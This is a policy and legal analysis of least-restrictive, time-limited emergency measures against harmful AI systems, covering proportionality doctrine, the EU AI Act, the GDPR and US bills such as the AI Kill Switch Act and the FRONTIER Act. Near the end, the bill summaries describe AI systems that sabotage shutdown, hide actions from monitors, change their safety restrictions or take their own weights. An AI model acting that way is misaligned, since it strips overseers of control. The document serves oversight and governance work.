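# Stopping imminent harm from AI systems with the least restrictive, time-limited measure

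## What the principle requires and where it comes from

People who run or regulate an AI system usually have more than one way to stop it from doing harm. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that answers questions, writes computer code and sends email, and one morning the assistant starts emailing customers' medical records to strangers. The company could switch off only the email function, or it could shut down the whole assistant. A shutdown would certainly end the leak, but it would also cut off every customer who only wanted help with code. Nobody yet knows whether the fault lies in the email function alone.

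The principle is that when an AI system poses an imminent risk of harm, whoever intervenes should take the least restrictive measure that would work and keep it in force only as long as the danger lasts. An intervention is any step by a developer, a deployer (a business that uses an AI system), a regulator or a court that restricts an AI system to prevent harm. Judges and officials worked out most of the principle's content in police law, constitutional law and trade law, long before anyone had to apply it to software.

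### Suitability, necessity and balance

European lawyers call this idea proportionality. The former German constitutional judge Dieter Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, traces it to late nineteenth-century Prussia, where statutes gave the police wide or vague powers and the administrative courts added a further check. A police measure needed a lawful purpose and had to be capable of serving it. If a less intrusive means was available, the police had to use it, and some courts also weighed the intrusion against the importance of the goal. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court began applying the test to statutes in the 1950s, and from there it spread to most of Europe.

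It also became a general principle of EU law. The European Court of Justice set out a standard formula in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture* (1990), usually known as *Fedesa*, a case about a ban on giving hormones to farm animals. Under this formula, a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures are appropriate, the authorities must choose the least onerous. The disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

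In a case from the pandemic, the German Federal Constitutional Court applied the whole test to an emergency. In April 2021 parliament passed a law called the "federal emergency brake". According to the court's press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021), the brake took effect in any city or district where the seven-day count of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row. Households there could meet only one outsider at a time, and people had to stay indoors from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., with exceptions. That November the court rejected the complaints against both rules (German Federal Constitutional Court, 2021).

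It began with suitability. A measure is suitable if it might help to achieve its aim. The experts broadly agreed that fewer contacts mean fewer infections, and that was enough. Few laws fail this test, but Grimm gives the example of a hunting statute that made falconers pass a shooting test, although they hunt with birds rather than guns.

A measure is necessary if no other measure would achieve the aim equally well while restricting people's rights less. The court considered several milder rules. Masks and distancing left some risk at every meeting, and people follow such rules less strictly at home. A ban only on meetings in public places would have missed the private gatherings behind many infections. Restrictions on areas smaller than a district would have burdened fewer people, but the court judged them less effective. It did not count tighter workplace rules as milder, because they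 would only have shifted the burden to other people.

The court then weighed the measure's burdens against its benefits, since a suitable and necessary measure can still do more harm than good. It compared serious losses of family life and companionship with the danger to life and the risk of overwhelmed hospitals, and found the compromise acceptable for a limited period. When the facts are uncertain, the comparison must also account for probabilities. According to Grimm, most German laws that fail the test fail at this balancing step. In Canada, whose Supreme Court uses nearly the same test, most fail on necessity.

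The court deferred to parliament on much of this because the science was unsettled and lives were at stake. An agency that orders one company to switch off one product looks more like the Prussian police than like a parliament, so courts would probably defer to it less.

### Least restrictive means in the United States

American constitutional law has no general principle of proportionality. Courts use the phrase "least restrictive means" mainly when applying strict scrutiny, the standard for the most suspect laws, such as those that restrict speech because of its content. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), strict scrutiny requires the government to prove that its law is the least speech-restrictive way of serving a compelling interest, while intermediate scrutiny, the other main standard in free-speech cases, requires it to prove only that the law is not substantially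 broader than necessary.

In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the US Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a federal law on online material harmful to minors. The government had to prove that the proposed alternatives would be less effective than the statute, and it had not done so for filtering software that parents can install. In a passage that the blog post *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004) reproduces, the Court also warned that any restriction on speech could pass if courts asked only whether it adds something to the existing rules. Courts should instead look for "the least restrictive means among available, effective alternatives".

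The Court has used similar reasoning outside speech. vLex's encyclopedia entry *Least Restrictive Means Test* gives the example of *Dean Milk Company v. Madison* (1951). Madison required milk sold there as pasteurized to come from an approved plant within five miles of the city center. The Court struck down the rule because reasonable alternatives could have protected health without discriminating against more distant dairies. It has not insisted on the least restrictive means for ordinary economic regulation, though, and does not always require it even for speech. In 2025 the majority applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law on age checks for pornographic websites. Justice Elena Kagan objected, in a dissent quoted in Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, that this standard excused Texas from looking for a less restrictive law.

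An American regulator who stops an AI product may therefore have no constitutional duty to choose the least restrictive measure, unless the order burdens speech in a way that triggers strict scrutiny. Such a duty would more often have to come from the statute that grants the power to stop the product.

### The alternative must work about as well

European and American judges share a condition that is easy to overlook. The necessity test normally compares a measure only with alternatives that are about equally effective. Write E for the harm that a measure prevents and B for the burden that it imposes. A measure m then fails the test only if some available alternative m′ has

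E(m′) ≥ E(m) and B(m′) < B(m).

A gentler measure that protects less does not satisfy the first half, so it does not automatically win.

In the leaking assistant example, suppose that a full shutdown would prevent all of the next 100 leaks, while switching off email would prevent only 90, because the assistant may also be exposing records through another channel. These numbers are invented. Switching off email is far less restrictive but also less effective, so the shutdown passes the necessity test. At the balance stage, an official must then decide whether preventing the last ten leaks justifies cutting off every customer. It may well not, but an official who decides this is accepting ten leaks and must be able to defend that choice.

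The UK Supreme Court faced the same issue when the whisky industry challenged Scotland's minimum price per unit of alcohol. The industry argued that a tax would be less restrictive and equally effective. The judges rejected this argument because they thought a minimum price was better aimed at the health hazards of cheap alcohol, according to Scottish Legal News' *Minimum unit pricing prevails as Supreme Court dismisses Scotch Whisky Association appeal*.

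There is less agreement on how close the two effects must be. The German court requires it to be clearly established that the alternative is equally effective "in every respect". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, is less strict. Its toolkit, *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right to the protection of personal data*, calls for alternatives that are real and "sufficiently and comparably effective", and it allows a combination of measures to count as one alternative. Under international trade law, a government chooses the level of protection it wants, and an alternative is effective enough if it reaches that level.

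The threshold version is probably the most workable in an emergency. Officials can seldom rank measures by their exact effect, but they can often judge whether one is effective enough. The least restrictive measure is then the effective enough one that limits lawful use and development least. If the company must prevent at least 85 leaks in 100, necessity alone is enough to choose the email switch. If it must prevent every leak, only the shutdown qualifies. Whoever sets the threshold therefore settles much of the dispute before anyone compares measures.

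Grimm observes that it is usually easy to find a less intrusive means but much harder to find out whether it would be as effective. When this is uncertain, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. The doubt counted against the government in *Ashcroft* but against the complainants in the German pandemic case.

### Acting before the facts are in

All these comparisons require some knowledge of what each measure would do, but in an emergency the authorities have little of it. A common legal solution is to let them act anyway and make the measure provisional.

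The clearest model comes from food trade, in the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement). According to the WTO's guide for the general public (2021), governments want to give consumers food that is safe by the standards they consider appropriate. Exporters worry that such standards can serve as disguised protectionism. Governments must therefore normally base these rules on a scientific assessment of the risk.

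Article 5.7 makes an exception for cases where the evidence is insufficient. UNCTAD's *Dispute Settlement*, a course from the United Nations' trade and development body, divides it into four conditions. The relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the government must base its measure on the pertinent information it has. It must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable period of time. A government may therefore act early, but it must then find out whether it was right. Lang (2008) noted that the consequences of neglecting this duty were not entirely clear.

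The European Commission took a similar position in its *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000), which explains how EU authorities should handle potentially serious but scientifically uncertain risks. They should keep measures proportional to the chosen level of protection and examine the costs and benefits of both acting and doing nothing. The Commission warned against aiming for zero risk and said that a total ban is not always a proportional response, though sometimes it is the only one possible. Authorities should also review their measures as the science develops and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

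A provisional measure can still last a long time, because the Commission tied its duration to the state of the evidence and set no fixed end date. In 1998 the EU lost a WTO dispute over the hormone ban from *Fedesa*, and in 2003 it recast the ban on five of the hormones as provisional. That provisional ban has lasted for more than twenty years.

The German court reasoned that the longer a measure stays in force, the less a legislature may rely on its original, uncertain forecast, if it could have obtained better findings. The emergency brake also had a fixed end date, 30 June 2021. Legislators do not always write such limits down. *Emergency! But What about Legal Protection in the EU?* (Binder, Karagianni and Scholten, 2018) compared eight emergency powers of EU bodies, one of them still a proposal, in fields from food to aviation. It found limited duration among the written safeguards for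 two of the eight and proportionality for one.

### Severity, scope and duration

"Less restrictive" can refer to a measure's severity, scope or duration, which people often conflate. Severity is how heavily the measure burdens those it affects. Scope is which models, functions, users, places and channels of access it covers. Duration is how long it lasts. A quick guide to privacy law from the EDPS (2020) divides these slightly differently. It uses "scope" for the number of people affected, "extent" for both the type of data and the length of time, and "intensity" for how precisely the data reveal someone's private life.

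A measure's severity, scope and duration can vary independently. Germany's curfew was severe, since it kept people indoors for seven hours a night, but it covered only districts above the threshold and could last about two months at most. A permanent cap of fifty emails a day would be mild but would apply to every user of the assistant. Cutting off a single business customer for an afternoon would be drastic for that customer but would affect nobody else. Neither the cap nor the cutoff is less restrictive in every respect, so someone has to compare the actual burdens.

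A short measure can still be severe. The German court accepted that a restriction is in principle less serious the shorter it lasts, but it noted that a meeting prevented by the rules cannot be recovered. Similarly, a hospital that loses its scheduling software for one crowded night cannot undo the disruption afterward. An official who keeps an order short therefore still has to consider how much it covers.

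### What is different about AI systems

The EU's AI Act applies proportionality mostly in advance, by sorting uses of AI according to risk. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a scale from bans to no mandatory requirements. Stopping a system that people already depend on is a different problem, and some features of AI change how the older tests apply to it.

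Many people and organizations can use the same AI model at once, so an order that shuts it down because of a fault at a bank also burdens a hospital or a schoolchild using it. A food authority, by contrast, can often recall a contaminated batch and leave the rest on the shelves. Whether an order against an AI model can be that narrow depends largely on whether the provider can separate the bank's use from everyone else's.

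Many of these models are hosted on the provider's servers, so the provider can often switch off a function within minutes, watch what happens, and shut down the rest if the harm continues. It may be able to restore service just as fast. That is a good reason to start with the smaller measure, as long as the harm that could occur in the meantime is bearable.

An open-weight model offers no such control. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone may have copied them to a machine the developer cannot reach. An order to the developer can stop downloads from its own site but cannot recall the copies. If the danger comes from those copies, the order may fail as unsuitable before anyone considers whether a less restrictive one would work. A short delay before publication also restricts the developer, but it takes effect before the public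 can copy the weights. After publication, the authorities have to deal with the people who host or run the copies, if they can find them.

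## Who can order a stop, and under what authority

The people who run an AI system can usually stop it fastest. In the example of the leaking assistant, an engineer at the company that built it could turn off the email function within minutes. A clinic that uses the assistant could disconnect it from its own mailbox almost as quickly. A regulator would first have to hear about the leak, find a legal basis and write an order, and a court could act only after somebody brought a case. But the company loses business by turning the function off, and if it refuses, only a public authority can force it to.

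### Developers and deployers

A developer that hosts its own model needs no special legal power to stop it, because its contracts normally let it suspend service. It can withdraw one function, block one customer or restore an earlier version. It can often judge best whether the fault is real, because it has the logs.

No American law guarantees that a developer keeps this ability. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, makes this point in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office for a bill that would require it. The gap matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent may have started programs on other companies' computers, and closing the account that launched the agent may not end those programs.

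A deployer can stop only its own use of an AI system, so its measure is often the narrowest one available. If a clinic disconnects an AI assistant from its mailbox, a hospital using the same assistant is unaffected. But the clinic sees only how the problem affects it. When a fault affects every customer, one change on the developer's servers is faster and more certain than having each customer disconnect separately.

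Neither company always has the right incentives. A developer may wait too long because it loses money in a shutdown, while the leak harms strangers. It may also stop too much, because a full shutdown is easy to defend afterward and customers bear much of the cost. The duty of proportionality binds public authorities, but a private company acting on its own initiative owes its customers only what its contracts and the applicable statutes require.

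The EU's AI Act turns some of these private choices into duties for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 20 requires the provider (whoever develops the system and puts it on the market) to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. Article 26 requires a deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

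These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### The EU procedure, step by step

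Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which remove unsafe products from the market. Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives them a procedure for AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article's start date was 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties, appears not to have changed it.

The procedure begins when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents such a risk. The authority must then evaluate whether the system complies with the act, and the companies involved must cooperate. Article 79 sets no deadline for this evaluation.

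If the authority finds a violation, it must promptly order the operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it from the market or recall it. "Operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so the order could go to either the assistant's developer or the clinic. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days and may have to be shorter under the rules for a particular product.

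If an operator fails to act in time, the authority must take provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it, or recall it. It must also notify the European Commission and the other member states of the measures, their duration, and the operator's arguments in reply.

The other countries and the Commission have three months from that notification to object. For practices that the act prohibits, such as social scoring, they have 30 days. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere in the EU must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

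Under Article 81, an objection sends the dispute to the Commission, which consults the country that acted and the operator. The Commission must decide within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system. Otherwise the country must withdraw the measure.

Suppose a national authority restricts a system and its notification arrives on 1 February 2027. Other countries could object until about 1 May, and the Commission would have until about 1 August to decide. For a prohibited practice, those deadlines would be about 3 March and 2 April. The restriction can stay in force in the first country throughout, so the deadlines mainly determine how long the rest of the EU may remain exposed to the system and how long a mistaken order may last.

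In an emergency, the slow steps are the earlier ones, the open-ended evaluation and the wait for corrective action. An authority can shorten that wait by setting a deadline of a day or less. Authorities also have a more direct power under Article 19 of the EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation, which requires them to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it presents a serious risk that no other effective means would eliminate. That last condition is a version of the least restrictive measure. Article 73 of the AI Act links this power to reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures.

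Article 79 allows corrective orders only when a system violates the act as well as posing a risk. Article 82 lets an authority require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The Commission then reviews the national measure and decides whether it is justified.

The Omnibus makes this harder in the meantime. If an authority discovers a dangerous hiring tool in early 2027, the relevant high-risk requirements may not apply yet, so there would be no violation of them to correct. The authority could still enforce the act's prohibitions and transparency rules. Whether it could use Article 82 is unclear, because that article covers high-risk systems that comply with the act's requirements, and those requirements would not yet be in effect.

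The leaking assistant, a general tool for email and computer code, is probably not high-risk, so Article 82 would not cover it even after 2027. An authority would need to show some other violation of the act or rely on another law.

### General-purpose models

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises the general-purpose models on which many products run. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its obligations. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, it can also ask the provider to take measures to reduce that risk. Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and the only condition the article states for this request is that it be necessary and appropriate.

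A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a Commission request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there binding. These enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026. Article 93 has no separate emergency procedure and no maximum duration, so the Commission would have to provide both in its own decision.

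If the company behind the leaking assistant also built the underlying model, Article 75 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the assistant. The AI Office could then deal with both the assistant and the model on its own.

### Data protection authorities

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may be the most useful European law when medical records leak. It applies to AI systems when they process personal data, whether or not they are high-risk under the AI Act. Privacy authorities can limit or ban such processing temporarily or permanently.

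When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally leads the case and consults the others. This can take a long time. Article 66 makes an exception for urgent cases. In exceptional circumstances, any authority concerned may immediately adopt provisional measures on its own territory to protect people's rights. The authority must specify how long the measures last, up to three months.

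An authority that thinks a final measure is urgent can ask the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, for an opinion or a binding decision, which the board must adopt within two weeks. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this route against Meta in 2023. Its authority had first imposed a three-month ban on certain behavioral advertising on Facebook and Instagram, even though Ireland's authority was in charge of the case. The board's *Urgent Binding Decision 01/2023* then directed the Irish authority to ban the practice throughout the European Economic Area.

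Under the AI Act, a national measure stands and spreads to other countries if nobody objects within three months, whereas a measure under Article 66 of the GDPR ends if nobody takes a further decision in that time. The GDPR therefore requires the authority that wants the restriction to act again to keep it, which fits the principle of a time-limited measure better. The AI Act protects the public better when a danger continues after officials have stopped paying attention to it.

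Article 66 does not help when the danger has little to do with personal data. A privacy authority that could stop an assistant from exposing patients' records would have trouble finding grounds to stop the same assistant from sabotaging a power plant.

### What American law already allows

The United States has no general statute for ordering a halt to a dangerous AI model. Regulators can use their powers over particular products, such as cars and medical devices, when those products contain AI. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used an export law, which Representative Lieu's office called awkward.

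For a consumer product such as the assistant, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could ask a federal court for an injunction if it had reason to believe the company was breaking the law against unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general have similar powers under state consumer law. An injured customer can also sue, but may have trouble getting an order that protects anyone else.

Courts are usually the slowest of these actors, but in an emergency a judge can issue a temporary restraining order under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure without first hearing the other side. The applicant must show by specific facts that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side can be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge may extend it once for a similar period for good cause. A well-prepared applicant can sometimes get an order on the day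 it files. Most of the delay comes before filing, while the applicant gathers evidence that may be on the developer's servers.

### State laws give warning

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

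Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. It has 15 days to report other critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, but the law gives no official the power to switch a model off. Reporting helps the authorities find out in time, but they must then act under some other law.

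California is still deciding how to implement SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If other legislatures copy SB 53 as it stands, their officials will be warned of danger but will have no power under the law to order a stop.

### Bills before Congress

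Four proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would give federal officials explicit power to stop or block the most capable models. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no progress on Kennedy's bill or two other AI proposals.

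Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the secretary of homeland security an emergency power to order developers of the most powerful AI systems to slow down or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The secretary would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before deciding. Developers would have to maintain the technical means to carry out such an order and preserve forensic records of incidents.

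The bill comes close to a least restrictive standard in one respect. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a "graduated response framework" that matches the government's tools to the severity of the incident, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. Supporters also argue that reliable ways to slow or stop AI systems would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers in riskier markets.

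On the same day, a group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would give the emergency power to the secretary of commerce instead. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary for AI security would advise on these decisions, but the secretary would not need that official's agreement.

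The power would reach anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An order would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act in concert with them. Businesses that only use a frontier model, and developers of smaller models, would normally fall outside the power. It also would not cover a leak of medical records, which is serious but far below the bill's threshold of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

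The secretary could learn of a danger in several ways. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents. The largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A smaller frontier developer could receive the same emergency order without having had a verifier.

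The July text also makes this procedure the only one that federal officials, including the president, may use to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could use another law for this purpose only if it expressly referred to this section. The clause would keep officials from avoiding the bill's time limits and hearings by using a looser statute, such as an export law. It would also leave no obvious substitute if the secretary of commerce hesitated. If Congress also passed the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could not use that act's shutdown power for the same kind of risk unless Congress added an express reference to this section.

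In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte defended the bill as a way to provide clear rules without undermining innovation. The bill's sponsors also wanted a single national standard, and the July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

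Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison for the newsletter *Transformer*. It still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

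Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and the secretary of commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

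The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not do so for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three they compare but call this delay its biggest problem. During those 18 months, the secretary could halt a model without most of the testing system meant to show when a halt is justified.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system, and independent organizations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice.

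### Who has to make the first move

The main difference between an emergency power and a licensing system is that a developer may go ahead under an emergency power until officials stop it, but must wait for their approval under a licensing system. When the evidence is thin or the agency is short of staff, an emergency power therefore tends to let dangerous models through, while a licensing system tends to hold back harmless ones.

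For a hosted model, an emergency power to order a stop will often be effective and less restrictive than requiring advance approval, provided someone notices the harm in time to respond. No order can recall the published copies of an open-weight model, so advance approval may be the only effective measure for such models.

Emergency orders and licensing overlap somewhat. The July FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, so the secretary could issue an emergency order before a model reached the public. But the secretary would first have to know about the danger, while a licensing system requires the developer to give the government its evidence. The SAFE AI Act combines elements of both, which makes sense if lawmakers expect some dangers to show up in testing and others only in use.

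People also disagree about whether an official should be able to block a model without first going to court. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomed a test that a court could enforce but questioned whether a regulated company should write it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

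A judge has no political stake in the company and can reject a weak case before the order does damage. A cabinet secretary can act sooner and has technical staff, but may also face pressure from the White House or the industry. Requiring a judge's approval would add little delay if the court could rule within hours, as it can on a temporary restraining order. The delay would be much longer if the government first had to prove a catastrophic risk with evidence that only the developer had. The case for letting an official act first is therefore strongest when the order lasts only a short time and a hearing follows quickly.

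The table shows where these powers stood on 5 December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who decides | Against whom | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79, 81 and 82 | In force; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | National market surveillance authority; the Commission settles disputes | Providers, deployers and other operators of AI systems | Corrective orders, then provisional restrictions |
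| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Requests to reduce risk, restrict, withdraw or recall, with fines for refusal |
| GDPR, Article 66 | In force | National privacy authority; the European board can follow with a binding decision | Organizations that process personal data | Urgent national measures for up to three months |
| US temporary restraining order, Rule 65 | In force | Federal judge | Parties to a case and those acting with them | Emergency order for up to 14 days if issued without notice, extendable |
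| California's SB 53 | In force | No official has a power to stop a model | Frontier developers | Incident reports and civil penalties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Secretary of homeland security | Developers of the most powerful systems | Emergency slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced July 2026; since revised | Secretary of commerce | Frontier developers | Emergency suspension or restriction, including before release |
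| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary released November 2026 | Commerce Department | Frontier developers | Power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Secretary of commerce | Frontier developers | Emergency halts and power to block release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 2026 | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release |
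| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft circulated to lawmakers | Judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Developers about to release a dangerous model | Court order blocking release |

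## Deciding whether harm is imminent

An official who may act before holding a hearing still has to decide whether the harm is imminent. Harm is imminent if it is already under way or is likely to happen before ordinary procedures could prevent it. How severe the harm would be is a separate question. A leak that will expose one customer's address tonight is imminent, even though the harm is minor. A fault that could bring down a power grid in three years is much more serious, but there is time for an ordinary investigation.

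### The test in workplace safety law

American workplace safety law states this idea most clearly. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the secretary of labor ask a federal court to stop dangerous work. The danger must be reasonably expected to cause death or serious physical harm "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" through the act's normal enforcement procedures.

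Those procedures are slow. An inspector issues a citation with a date for fixing the hazard, and the employer has 15 working days to contest it. If the employer contests it in good faith, the employer doesn't have to fix the hazard until a review commission decides. Workers in a deep trench with unsupported walls could be buried long before then, so the danger is imminent. A machine loud enough to damage workers' hearing over several years is also a serious hazard, but a citation can deal with it in time.

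Sometimes the harm is far off but the chance to prevent it is not. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, accepts that a toxic substance can be an imminent danger even if the illness comes later. Asbestos may cause cancer decades after someone inhales it, but nobody can get the fibers out again. The clock therefore has to run to the last moment at which stepping in would still work. Write c for the time left until that moment and p for the time that ordinary procedures need. The harm is imminent if

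c < p.

With an open-weight model, the last moment to prevent harm may be publication. If a developer plans to publish a model tomorrow that could help someone build a weapon over the next two years, c, the time left to act, is one day. If the model stays on the developer's servers, c is much longer, because the developer can still cut off the would-be attacker next month if it notices them.

The value of p depends on the law and on the people involved. Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, authorities first carry out an evaluation that has no deadline, and the operator can then get up to 15 working days to correct a violation, so even a fairly slow harm could occur before the correction. But if the provider is already switching off the faulty function, p may be ten minutes, and no official needs to use an emergency power. OSHA's inspectors likewise ask the employer to remove the danger voluntarily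 before the agency goes to court.

Under this definition, a slow agency will find more emergencies than a fast one. The sensible fix is to count only the time ordinary procedures would take if officials pursued them diligently.

### The Kill Switch Act: an incident that has occurred

A trigger is the set of facts that an official must find before using an emergency power. The two main bills of July 2026 have very different triggers, and neither matches the workplace test.

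Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the secretary of homeland security may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the AI system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages;
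- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorization.

Only the second kind requires damage. The others are warning signs, so the secretary could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. For example, the secretary could issue an order the same day an agent hid its actions from monitoring software. The loss-of-control category is also very broad, with no minimum level of harm. On a literal reading, it covers a system that pursues some trivial goal of its own. The main check on this breadth is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary therefore has to consider immediacy when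 choosing a measure, but not when deciding whether the power exists.

The trigger comes too late for harms that give no such warning. Suppose a hospital system uses AI software to calculate drug doses, and engineers discover on Tuesday that a scheduled change to the drug list will make the software recommend lethal doses from Wednesday. The software has not hidden anything, resisted shutdown or pursued a strange goal, so if the company refused to act, the secretary would have to wait until at least ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million.

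The bill's forward-looking standard is meant for companies. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the secretary must consider requiring graduated responses when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". Companies would also need the technical means to suspend accounts that they or the secretary identify as posing such a risk. The secretary's own emergency power begins only after an incident. Extending it to credible risks would be a small change to the text and would cover the hospital.

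### The FRONTIER Act: a risk that is present or impending

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce must find that the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion.

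The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. The secretary would not have to wait for deaths at the hospital, but a plain dosing error might not fit any of these categories.

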